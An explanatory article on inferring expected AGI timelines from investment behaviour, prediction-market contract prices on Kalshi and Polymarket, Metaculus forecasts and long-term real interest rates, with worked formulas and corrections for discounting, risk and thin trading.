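# Inferring expected AI timelines from funding and investment behaviour

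## What does it mean to read an AI timeline from someone's money?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of ability or effect. The level people ask about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers often collect timelines through expert surveys or forecasting websites. They can also try to infer them from how people invest, because someone who buys shares in an AI company or lends to a data-centre builder acts partly on a view of what AI will do and when. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, which means learning what people believe or want from what they choose, given what they give up to choose it.

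Inferring timelines from investment is appealing because a wrong investment costs more than a wrong answer to a survey. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the AI spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as an implicit forecast. They estimate this spending at more than $300 billion a year and note that the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received roughly $500 million over a decade. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) argue more generally that if investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, it should affect many forward-looking decisions, and so the prices of long-lived assets with no direct link to AI, such as government bonds. By transformative AI they mean AI with a large and sustained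 effect on living standards, including through the risk of human extinction.

An investment depends on the investor's beliefs, but also on the gains and losses at stake and on constraints such as cash, credit and the supply of chips. Inferring the beliefs requires knowing the rest. If a pension fund's rules forbid it to hold private companies, the fact that it owns no shares in a private AI laboratory is no evidence of what its managers believe. A company that wants twice as many chips as manufacturers can deliver spends less than its managers' beliefs would justify. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still decide differently.

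### Four dates

"When will AGI arrive?" is also several questions in one. A system with the relevant capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later it starts to earn serious revenue, and later still it may change the whole economy in ways that economists can measure in productivity, wages or growth. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate capability, deployment and societal transformation, and they observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. History gives little guidance on how long the gaps will be. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

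Investors also have to consider a fourth date, when other investors come to expect all this. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund built on the expectation of rapid AI progress. According to the economist Basil Halperin, in the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise eventually, as bond traders recognize AI's importance. A bet on that rise pays off when the traders change their minds, which could happen years before the economy changes, or even if it never does.

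Many investors need only one of the four. A lender to a data-centre builder needs revenue to arrive before the loan falls due, and need not care whether growth statistics ever change. A trader who plans to sell in eighteen months needs buyers to be more excited by then, and the trade can work whether AGI comes in 2029, in 2049 or never. A worker deciding how much to save for retirement should care mostly about the economy-wide date. Almost nobody makes money directly from a capability merely existing, except perhaps the laboratory that can use the system for its own research.

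### The threshold rule

Take an investment that pays off only if AI reaches some level by a deadline. Call the gain in that case G, the loss otherwise L, and the investor's probability of success p. The expected profit is pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero exactly when

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of success at which the investment is worth making. The invented figures below describe three investors who each invest $100 million.

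| Investor | Gain if AI arrives in time | Loss if it does not | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buying chips that it could rent out for ordinary computing | $380 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Venture fund buying shares in a young AI company | $900 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Late buyer of shares whose price already assumes success | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |

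An outsider who sees the cheque but does not know which of the three wrote it can conclude only that the writer puts the chance above 5 per cent. If the outsider learns that it was the late buyer, the minimum rises to 50 per cent, but the buyer's estimate could still be anywhere between that and 100 per cent. An investor who had the cash and the opportunity but declined probably puts the chance below the threshold.

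A single investment doesn't reveal when an investor expects AGI. Suppose the venture fund's deadline is the end of 2036. A manager who is nearly sure of AGI by 2028 and one who gives it a 12 per cent chance by 2036, and otherwise expects it in the 2070s, would both invest. We can infer a date only when one investor faces similar stakes with different deadlines. If that investor refuses a bet that is worth taking only if AGI has at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, but accepts the equivalent bet for 2036, the year by which they see a 10 per cent chance of arrival lies between the two. Investors rarely make such comparable pairs of choices in public.

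The rule also treats a dollar in 2036 as equal to a dollar now. Investors apply a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future money to compare it with money today. At 8 per cent a year, the $1 billion that the venture fund hopes to collect after ten years (its stake plus the gain) is worth about $463 million at the start, and the threshold rises from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. For the same payoff, an investment is therefore evidence of more confidence the longer the investor must wait to be paid.

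### Why a price is not a probability

A price looks more informative than a cheque because it is a number, while a cheque shows only that someone agreed to fund something. If a contract pays $1 should some event happen, and it trades at 30 cents, the implied probability is 30 per cent. This is the figure taken directly from the price, before any correction for interest, risk, fees and thin trading, and those corrections can be large.

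Delay is the simplest of them. For months, traders on the betting site Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract worth $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses this case to show that a contract can trade below a dollar even when traders are nearly certain it will pay out. The buyer earns roughly 4.2 per cent but has to lock the money away for most of the year, so Gebele and Matthes model the price as the expected payoff multiplied by a discount factor for the wait. Because the contracts for and against his return always pay $1 between them, the one for it cost about 4 cents, which surely implied a higher probability than most traders believed. In an earlier model by Page and Clemen (2013), traders who discount the future and earn no interest on their stakes don't bet when their own belief is close to the price. They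 are especially reluctant to buy the favourite, because it costs more. A contract on AGI by some improbably early year could look overpriced for the same reason.

Risk is another reason that prices can differ from investors' beliefs. Halperin notes in the Future of Life Institute episode that shares have historically returned about 7 per cent a year after inflation, and bonds about 2. Much of the difference compensates shareholders for risk, because shares tend to fall in recessions, when their owners are also most likely to lose their jobs. A share price can therefore be low because any losses would probably come at a bad time, even if investors aren't pessimistic about the average outcome.

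Andrews and Farboodi give the general rule, which is standard in finance:

V = E[M × Y].

Here V is the price today and Y is the future payoff, which may vary across possible states of the world. M, the stochastic discount factor, is what an extra dollar in a given state is worth to investors now, and E is the probability-weighted average over all the states. For most assets M varies within modest limits, but advanced AI might raise or lower it a lot.

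A sudden leap in AI could make an extra dollar more valuable to the typical household. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote from Chen's specification, models a leap that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household ends up consuming 25 per cent less, and with the risk aversion that the model assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to it as without the leap. AI shares pay well after the leap, so the household wants them as a hedge, a holding that pays off when the rest of one's wealth or income suffers. In the model, a 1 per cent chance of the leap in any period is enough to make AI shares roughly twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. Readers who took such prices as a sign of confidence in AI's arrival would greatly overestimate that confidence. A risk of extinction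 weakens the effect, because a hedge is worth nothing to a household that does not survive.

AI could also make money nearly worthless. After an extinction nobody is left to value a payout, and Andrews and Farboodi add that an extra dollar might also be worth nothing in a society where everyone can consume without limit. M is then zero, so a bet that pays only in those states should be worth nothing today, however likely investors think those states are. They also show that the ratio between the prices of two assets paying out on the same date depends only on the states in which money keeps some value. Comparing the price of an AI bet with that of a bond of the same maturity therefore cannot show how likely investors think extinction or unlimited consumption is. The level of bond prices can, which is one reason economists have turned to long-term interest rates.

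The threshold rule can account for all this with one more variable, m, which is the value of a dollar if AI arrives in time relative to its value if AI does not. If the stake is small relative to the investor's wealth and we ignore delay, the condition becomes p > L / (mG + L). The venture fund's threshold was 10 per cent with m equal to 1. It falls to about 3 per cent with Chen's value of 3.2 and rises to 53 per cent when m is 0.1. When m is zero, no belief short of certainty justifies the investment.

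An outsider cannot fix this by watching more bets of the same kind. An investor who puts the chance of AI arriving at 25 per cent and values a dollar equally whether or not it does will accept and refuse the same small bets as one who puts the chance at 10 per cent and values a dollar three times as highly if AI arrives. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes the long-standing problem that ordinary choice data cannot identify beliefs unless one also assumes that the worth of a payoff does not depend on the state in which it arrives. Tsakas's remedy is to add another uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the original question is settled. That may work in an experiment, but asset markets seldom supply such an event. People who infer timelines from AI investment usually make the assumption instead, though it is unusually doubtful for AI.

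### Whose belief, and is it any good?

A market price also doesn't represent any particular person's view. It settles where the marginal trader is indifferent between buying and selling, and traders with more money move it further. In the Future of Life Institute episode, Halperin contrasts this with forecasting sites, which roughly track average opinion.

Economists disagree about how far the price can stray from traders' average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed traders who care only about expected winnings and stake their whole budget on one side. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about three "yes" contracts or one and a half "no" contracts, so the market balances when a third of the money backs "yes". The average belief could then be anywhere from 11 to 55 per cent. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market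 Prices as Probabilities*, replied that such risky betting is a special case. If traders are cautious in one standard way, logarithmic utility, the price equals their average belief weighted by wealth. Under other common forms of caution, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief if beliefs do not differ too much, though the gap is wider when the price is near 0 or 1.

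Their reassurance is weaker for AGI. They warn that it may not hold when beliefs are very widely spread or split into two camps. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Weighting by wealth can also pull the average far from what most traders believe. If a thousand traders with $1,000 each put the chance of AGI by some date at 5 per cent, and one trader with $9 million puts it at 50 per cent, the wealth-weighted average is about 45 per cent.

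Real investors are split in this way. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin describes people in San Francisco moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that something like another industrial revolution is close, while prices in the far larger financial markets reflect no strong confidence in it. One argument for siding with the larger markets is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so beating the market is hard. Cochrane (2013), explaining the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 definition, says that when there is a sign an asset will be worth more, competing traders buy it until its price has caught up.

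Revealed preference shows only what investors expect. If the efficient market hypothesis holds, everyone else should expect the same. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if prices show no sign of transformative AI in the next few decades, then either it is unlikely to come that soon or markets are making an enormous mistake, and that anyone who believes the latter should ask why nobody has corrected it by trading.

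That question has decent answers. Prices cannot reflect information that never leaves a laboratory. Correcting a distant mispricing ties up money for years, which is why, as Halperin says in the Future of Life Institute episode, hopeless candidates can keep absurd odds four years before an American presidential election. And a trader who expects money to lose its value by the time the bet pays off has little reason to place it. The hypothesis is probably strongest for the fourth date, where the profit arrives while money still buys things, and weakest for extinction or unlimited abundance. Even if a price is perfectly efficient, extracting a probability from it requires a model of M.

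### How much evidence is a given investment?

Investors can behave the same way for many reasons, so nearly any investment is consistent with short timelines, and checking for consistency reveals little. A better test is how many times more likely the behaviour would be if the investor expected short timelines than if they expected long ones. An observer should multiply their prior odds that the investor expects short timelines by this likelihood ratio.

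Suppose an observer starts with a 30 per cent chance that a cloud company's managers expect AGI within five years, and then sees the company build a large data centre. If managers with that belief would build it nine times in ten, and managers who expected only steady growth in demand would build it six times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to 39 per cent. Now suppose the observer starts with the same 30 per cent for a private investor, who then stops paying into a retirement account and takes out the longest fixed-rate loan on offer. These decisions involve far less money than the data centre but could be stronger evidence. Perhaps only 20 per cent of people with short timelines would go that far, but if 2 per cent of everyone else would, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the probability rises to 81 per cent.

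The figures are invented, and in real cases the second, how often people with long timelines would do the same thing, is the hard one to estimate. Sarma and colleagues give two reasons to set it high for the largest technology companies: they may be spending out of fear that a rival will get there first, and they have few comparably attractive places to put so much capital. A third concern is circularity, because the biggest spenders are often also the most vocal in predicting early AGI. An observer who multiplies one ratio for a company's spending by another for its chief executive's predictions may be counting a single belief twice.

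## What do prediction-market prices say about when AGI will arrive?

Prediction markets come closest to offering a direct bet on when AGI will arrive. The two largest are Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. On both, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a company announces AGI before a deadline and nothing otherwise. Kalshi lists contracts for several deadlines, so an outsider can compare the prices of nearly identical bets with different deadlines, which a single investment doesn't allow.

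### What the contracts pay on

Kalshi's broadest AGI contract covers any company, public or private, as long as its existence is verifiable and at least two news organisations on a set list have covered its finances or profile. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a crypto wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, lists the rules. The company must officially and explicitly announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" does not count.

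A second Kalshi contract concerns OpenAI alone. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, it pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has achieved AGI, with OpenAI as the source. Polymarket's equivalent has a deadline of 31 December 2026. According to Struct's tracking page for that market, *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, an announcement by an official representative is enough, and a consensus of credible reporting can help settle the outcome.

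None of these rules defines AGI or asks for a test of what the system can do. The contracts therefore pay on none of the four dates in the previous section (capability, revenue, economic change, a shift in other investors' expectations) but on a fifth, the day a company chooses to use the word. The chance of that is

P(announcement) = c × a + (1 − c) × f,

where c is the chance that AGI exists by the deadline, a is the chance that the company announces it if it does, and f is the chance that the company announces it anyway if it does not. Suppose one trader puts these at 50, 80 and 10 per cent, and another at 20, 85 and 35 per cent. Both arrive at 45 per cent, and both would think 45 cents a fair price, though the first considers AGI two and a half times as likely as the second.

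Companies' incentives can affect both a and f. A start-up that wants attention could declare AGI at any time, and two news profiles would make its declaration count under Kalshi's rules. A leading laboratory might avoid the word because it invites regulation, or because its business contracts attach consequences to it. The prices suggest that traders take this seriously. In early June 2026, the contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 last traded at 72 cents, while the one on OpenAI was near 45 cents about a week later. Taken at face value, these prices imply at least a 27% probability that some other company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI doesn't.

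Kalshi also bans anyone with material non-public information from trading the any-company contract, which presumably excludes the best-informed traders, such as a researcher who has just seen a laboratory's newest results. People may break the ban, and The Information has described AI companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. But to the extent that the ban works, the price reflects what outsiders can guess about an insider's decision.

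### From nested prices to a timeline

A contract that pays if OpenAI announces before 2030 also pays if it announces before 2028, so the difference between the two prices is the implied probability of an announcement in 2028 or 2029. It is usually more informative to ask how likely an announcement is in a given period if none has come earlier. Writing F(s) and F(t) for the prices, in dollars, of contracts with an earlier deadline s and a later deadline t, that is

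[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

For a period of n years, the equivalent constant yearly chance is

1 − {[1 − F(t)] / [1 − F(s)]}^(1/n).

In mid-June 2026, Kalshi's OpenAI contracts stood near 5 cents (before 2027), 29 cents (before 2028) and 45 cents (before 2030). These prices imply a chance of about 25 per cent (24/95) that an announcement would come in 2027 if none came in 2026. For 2028 and 2029 together, the chance was about 23 per cent (16/71) if none had come earlier, or 12 per cent a year. If that yearly rate continued, the cumulative chance would pass 50 per cent in the autumn of 2030.

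It's odd that 2027 should be twice as likely as the years on either side. (The 5 cents for the remaining six and a half months of 2026 works out at about 9 per cent a year.) Earlier prices, listed on Solflare's page for the OpenAI contract, had no such peak. The three contracts then stood at 15, 26 and 44 cents, which implied a 13 per cent chance for 2027 and 13 per cent a year for the two years after. By June the nearest contract had lost ten cents, presumably because time was running out, but the "before 2028" contract had gained three. Perhaps traders moved the missing probability from 2026 into 2027 instead of spreading it over later years. That would be reasonable if they thought OpenAI was on course but slightly late, and less so if a year without an announcement should have made them doubt the whole schedule.

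The figure for 2028 and 2029 has been steadier. Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* lists the OpenAI contracts at 28.8 cents (before 2028) and 46 cents (before 2030), which again implies 13 per cent a year.

The any-company contracts give a much less stable timeline. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) lists them on 28 March 2026 at 56 cents (before 2029), 57 cents (before 2030) and 62 cents (before 2031). These prices imply a 2 per cent chance of a first announcement in 2029 and a 12 per cent chance in 2030, in each case assuming none has come earlier. Solflare's page for the same contracts lists them at 64, 71 and 73 cents, which imply chances of 19 and 7 per cent. The yearly figures are probably mostly noise, because each is calculated from a small difference between two large prices, and it is hard to think of news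 that would make 2029 eight times as likely and 2030 only about half as likely. If both of the March prices behind the 2029 figure were wrong by one cent, the true figure could be anything from minus 2 to plus 7 per cent.

These prices also change quickly. The price for "any company before 2030" rose from 57 to 72 cents in the ten weeks to 8 June, so every timeline calculated here soon goes out of date.

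### Thin trading

Prices for different deadlines can be inconsistent when few people trade. On 8 June 2026, the last price for "any company before 2030" was 72 cents and the last price for "before 2031" was 69 cents. The second price should have been at least as high as the first, since any announcement before 2030 is also before 2031. Similarly, in PredictMarketCap's March prices, a contract on an announcement before April 2028 cost 51 cents and one on an announcement before July 2028 cost 48 cents.

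At the June prices, a trader could in principle profit without any view about AI, but the trade was not available on 8 June. Buying "yes" on 2031 for 69 cents and "no" on 2030 for 28 cents would cost 97 cents. The pair pays $1 if an announcement comes before 2030 or if none comes by the end of 2030, and $2 if one comes during 2030. However, the percentages on Kalshi's site are the prices of the last trades, which may be hours or days old. To make the trade, someone has to be offering the 2031 contract for less than someone else is bidding for the 2030 one.

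Fees would have removed most of the profit anyway. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee up to April 2025 for accepting another trader's offer as 7 cents × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. Under that formula, the two purchases would have cost about 2.9 cents in fees, for a guaranteed gain of 3 cents that might not arrive until the end of 2030. An inconsistency of a few cents can therefore last indefinitely, and the yearly probabilities are calculated from price differences of that size.

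These markets involve little money. Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* puts the total volume of Kalshi's OpenAI contracts at about $810,000. The four largest technology companies spend that much on AI every minute and a half, based on the RAND report's figure of $300 billion a year. For the Polymarket contract, Struct counts 504 traders and a volume of $78,000, or about $155 per trader, with some $9,000 available to trade against. Volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands, so open interest, the amount still staked on the outcome, is normally smaller.

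People do bet on AI, but they prefer questions that settle soon. The Information reported nearly $10 million of bets related to a single OpenAI model. On Struct's page, a contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company on 30 June has forty times the volume of the AGI contract.

### Waiting for the money

AGI contracts can tie up money for years. Consider a trader who plans to hold a contract for T years until it settles, and who could earn a yearly return r elsewhere. If the trader's own probability is q and the price is P, buying "yes" beats the alternative only if

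q > P(1 + r)^T,

and buying "no" beats it only if

1 − q > (1 − P)(1 + r)^T.

In June 2026, the OpenAI contract for "before 2030" traded at 45 cents with three and a half years to run. If traders can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, "yes" is worth buying only for those who put the chance above 52 per cent, and "no" only for those who put it below 37 per cent. Traders whose estimates fall in between do better to buy neither. If they expect to earn 8 per cent a year from a share portfolio instead, that range widens to between 28 and 59 per cent. These ranges are a little too wide, because traders can sell early and a "yes" contract pays out early if the announcement comes early.

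Forgone interest also pushes prices towards 50 per cent. Suppose a five-year contract costs 10 cents and a trader is certain that the event won't happen. Buying "no" costs 90 cents and returns a dollar after five years, while 90 cents in a 4 per cent bond would grow to $1.09. Even a certain sceptic therefore has no reason to buy "no" until the price of "yes" rises above about 18 cents. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, traces this argument to a 2012 model by Antweiler. When the price is near 20 cents, a two-cent error offers a return of roughly 10 per cent to someone who buys "yes" but only 2.5 per cent to someone who buys "no", so sceptics drop out first and prices end up too high. Above 50 cents, buyers of "yes" drop out first and prices end up too low.

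Page and Clemen, whose model makes a similar prediction, tested it on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Prices matched the frequency of outcomes reasonably well when a market was close to ending. When the end was further off, contracts on unlikely events were priced too high and contracts on likely events too low, by between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points according to Maresca's summary.

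Impatience might not be the only cause, however. Traders also know less about distant events, and the two effects are hard to separate in real data. Maresca tried to isolate the effect of delay by building artificial markets in which language models traded. The markets settled after either four days or two years, with or without interest on open positions. The traders received the same information in every version, and Maresca knew the true probability of the event. The longer wait increased the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 in an extension of Antweiler's model. It had a much larger effect on participation. Traders put 75 per cent of their wealth into the four-day market and 17 per cent into the two-year one. Paying interest raised the two-year share to 62 per cent and removed about 83 per cent of the loss of accuracy.

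Language models may be more sensible traders than people, as Maresca acknowledges. Some AGI contracts also take longer than two years to resolve, and the traders in the experiment could reason from shared information towards a correct answer, which nobody betting on AGI can do. So the experiment is decent evidence that delay alone need not distort prices much, but it doesn't help much in estimating how distorted AGI prices are.

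Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024. Polymarket followed in September 2025, paying a fixed 4 per cent on selected long-dated contracts. With interest, r in the formulas above is replaced by roughly the difference between r and the interest rate. A trader who expects 8 per cent from shares and earns 4 per cent on the contract stays out of the market if the probability they assign is between about 37 and 52 per cent, compared with 28 to 59 per cent without interest. The interest is less attractive than a bond's because it depends on the position's current value. In Maresca's example, a trader who spends $500 on contracts that then halve in price earns interest on $250.

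Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount traders require for waiting until a contract settles. They searched Polymarket for contracts on which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and did not later collapse. They took the highest of these prices at each distance from settlement and assumed that the traders involved had almost no doubt left, so the remaining gap between the price and a dollar was the discount for waiting. For example, a certain winner that costs 97 cents with 180 days to go implies a required return of 6.4 per cent a year. Correcting other prices for this discount removed between 48 and 88 per cent of the tendency of near-certain contracts to look cheaper the further they were from settlement.

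Gebele and Matthes's estimate of the discount for waiting is probably too high. As they recognise, excluding contracts that collapsed removes the cases in which traders were right to worry, so some of the remaining discount may reflect ordinary doubt about the outcome. The estimate also comes from near-certain contracts. When a contract trades at 45 cents, there is no comparable way to separate the discount for waiting from traders' doubt about the outcome.

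### Longshots and favourites

Contracts on unlikely events can be overpriced even shortly before they close. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Contracts with higher prices won more often, but people who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60 per cent of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Ten days of lost interest cannot explain losses of that size. In the paper's model, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances are enough to produce them. At a similar rate of loss, a 5-cent contract wins about 2 per cent of the time, so 2 per cent is a better estimate than 5 per cent of the chance in June that OpenAI's "before 2027" contract would pay out.

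Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, covers longer waits, with 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted the equation

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(price),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). If a is zero and b is 1, prices are accurate, and a b above 1 means that they sit too close to 50 per cent. On Kalshi the average b was 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month from the end, at which point a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 75 per cent. Le found no bias right at the close, where Bürgi and colleagues did find one. Part of the reason may be that Le left out prices below 5 and above 95 cents, where many of Kalshi's contracts trade.

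The size of the correction depends on the subject. More than a month before resolution, b was 1.73 for politics, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. Technology wasn't one of Le's categories, but AGI may have most in common with politics, where Le suspects that large opposing bets by confident partisans cancel out and keep the price near 50%. The table applies the average and political corrections to the June prices for OpenAI, with a set to zero. The last two columns assume no earlier announcement.

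| | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2030 | Chance in 2027 | Yearly chance in 2028 and 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi price | 5% | 29% | 45% | 25% | 12% |
| Average correction (b = 1.32) | 2% | 23% | 43% | 22% | 14% |
| Political correction (b = 1.73) | 0.6% | 18% | 41% | 17% | 16% |

The cumulative chance by the end of 2029 hardly changes, because 45 cents is already close to the middle of the price range, but the yearly pattern changes a lot. With the political correction, the hump in 2027 almost disappears, and OpenAI is about equally likely to announce AGI in each of the three years. Le's "more than a month" covers both waits of five weeks and waits of years, so the corrected figures are only illustrations. Still, anyone arguing from the shape of this timeline, and not just its level, has to show that the shape remains after such a correction.

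### Forecasts without money

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when AGI will arrive to earn points and reputation. Its best-known question on the subject requires a single system to pass a long Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on exams in general knowledge and programming. A company's announcement alone would not resolve the question. Forecasters can also spread their probability over many decades, while the latest deadline in Kalshi's any-company markets is the end of 2030.

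Metaculus avoids the problem of tied-up capital by the way it scores people. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports probability r scores ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Someone whose real belief is q expects

q ln(r) + (1 − q) ln(1 − r),

which is highest when r equals q. Marking the score down because it arrives in 2040 shrinks the whole expression without moving its peak, so impatience gives no reason to shade the forecast towards 50 per cent. It does weaken the reason to take much trouble over it. Old predictions can also linger, since leaving one in place ties up no money.

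The scoring rule does not remove every distortion that money brings. A forecaster who would care half as much about their Metaculus ranking if AGI arrived would maximise the score's expected value to them by reporting a 33 per cent chance of AGI when they believed it was 50 per cent. Few people probably calculate like that over points, but someone with serious money at stake has a practical reason to consider what a dollar would be worth after AGI.

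Manifold, where people trade with play money, falls between the two. The Information found Manifold traders about evenly split on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036, when prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11 to 15 per cent chance that OpenAI would announce it in the following year. These numbers are compatible because a company can announce AGI years before most people would agree it exists.

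Metaculus probably has the better question for estimating when AGI will arrive, but its forecasters are the wrong group for inferring what investors expect, since they risk no capital and needn't own any. Kalshi's traders do risk money, but not much of it. The median transaction in Bürgi and colleagues' sample was $35, even though Kalshi's licence allows bets of any size. The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors* describes an exchange still trying to attract large funds by developing contracts they could use to protect themselves against losses. Their arrival would make the prices better evidence of what large investors think, though a fund that buys "yes" as insurance may knowingly pay more than it believes the contract is worth.

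## What do long-term interest rates say about expected AI timelines?

Government bonds are a less direct bet on AI than Kalshi's contracts, but bond traders have far more money at stake and look much further ahead. They also don't care whether a company chooses to use the word AGI. However, bond prices depend on nearly everything investors expect of the next few decades, so inferring anything about AI from them requires a theory of how AI would affect those prices.

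The real interest rate is what a lender earns after subtracting expected inflation. American investors can observe it in the yields of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued that long-term real rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have little or no reason to save if they think they will soon be very rich or dead, so there is less money to lend and borrowers have to pay more for it.

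In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of minus 2.4 per cent. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 per cent over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 per cent. From these low rates, Chow and colleagues concluded that, unless markets were badly wrong, transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, defines transformative AI as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction. This definition is demanding, because an AI system could match people at most intellectual work and earn its owners a fortune without doing either.

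### The formula

Consider a household that could consume a little less this year and lend what it saves at a real rate r, so that each unit lent returns e^r units next year. The household is impatient, which multiplies the value of the repayment by e^(−ρ). It lives to spend the money with probability e^(−h), where h is the yearly risk of death. And if its consumption grows at a rate g, an extra unit will matter less to it next year, by a factor of e^(−γg). Here γ measures how much people dislike consuming unequal amounts at different times. The household is indifferent between spending and lending when

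e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−h) × e^(−γg) = 1,

and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + γg + h.

If the interest rate were lower than this, households would try to save less and borrow more until it rose. With impatience of 1 per cent a year, γ equal to 1 and no risk of death, growth of 2 per cent implies a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent. Real rates never exceeded 5 per cent in the data Chow and colleagues collected for their post.

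A 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate by five points, as much as five points of extra growth would in this example. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this makes interest rates particularly useful for testing the beliefs of people in San Francisco, who tend to predict either enormous prosperity or human extinction. The two predictions can have opposite effects on share prices. But a high interest rate wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

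The formula assumes that the household knows how fast its consumption will grow. If growth is uncertain, with variance v, and follows the usual bell curve, the rate becomes

r = ρ + γg + h − ½γ²v.

The last term reflects precautionary saving. An extra dollar is worth most in the outcomes where the household is poorest, so uncertainty makes saving more attractive and lowers the rate. The effect is tiny in normal times. If γ is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, uncertainty lowers the rate by 0.08 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, which isn't absurd for a technology that might bring either explosive growth or a slump, it lowers the rate by eight points and cancels the effect of four extra points of expected growth. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter use a model to infer both high expected growth and large uncertainty from technology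 companies' spending on AI, and these push the rate in opposite directions.

### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues think much of this work measured real rates badly. Most bonds aren't protected against inflation, so researchers had to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from bond yields, and they usually extrapolated that estimate from past inflation. For the United States in September 2023, this method would have given an estimate of 3.7 per cent, when professional forecasters expected 2.7 per cent. Tyler Cowen has proposed a law that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong, and in their post Chow and colleagues say the law has held up largely because of this measurement problem.

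Chow and colleagues used the yields of inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. They also used ordinary ten-year bonds, subtracting from their yields an estimate of the risk of government default and professional inflation forecasts, which came from a survey covering 89 countries over about 30 years. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, the yield on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher, in samples of roughly 400 observations. In the larger sample of ordinary bonds, the difference was only 0.19 points. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, in which the real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 point for each extra point of expected growth, averaging about half a point. Andrews and Farboodi, describing the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper, report that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected growth and the growth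 that followed.

A rise of half a point in real rates for each point of expected growth is half of what the formula gives when γ is 1. Even so, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 per cent would raise real rates by about 14 points, which would be easy to detect. However, that figure extrapolates far beyond the main estimates, which leave out cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys. Growth expectations also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in real rate changes. A change in rates of one or two points is therefore poor evidence of any change in expected growth, and the argument depends on AI's effect being large enough to outweigh everything else that moves rates.

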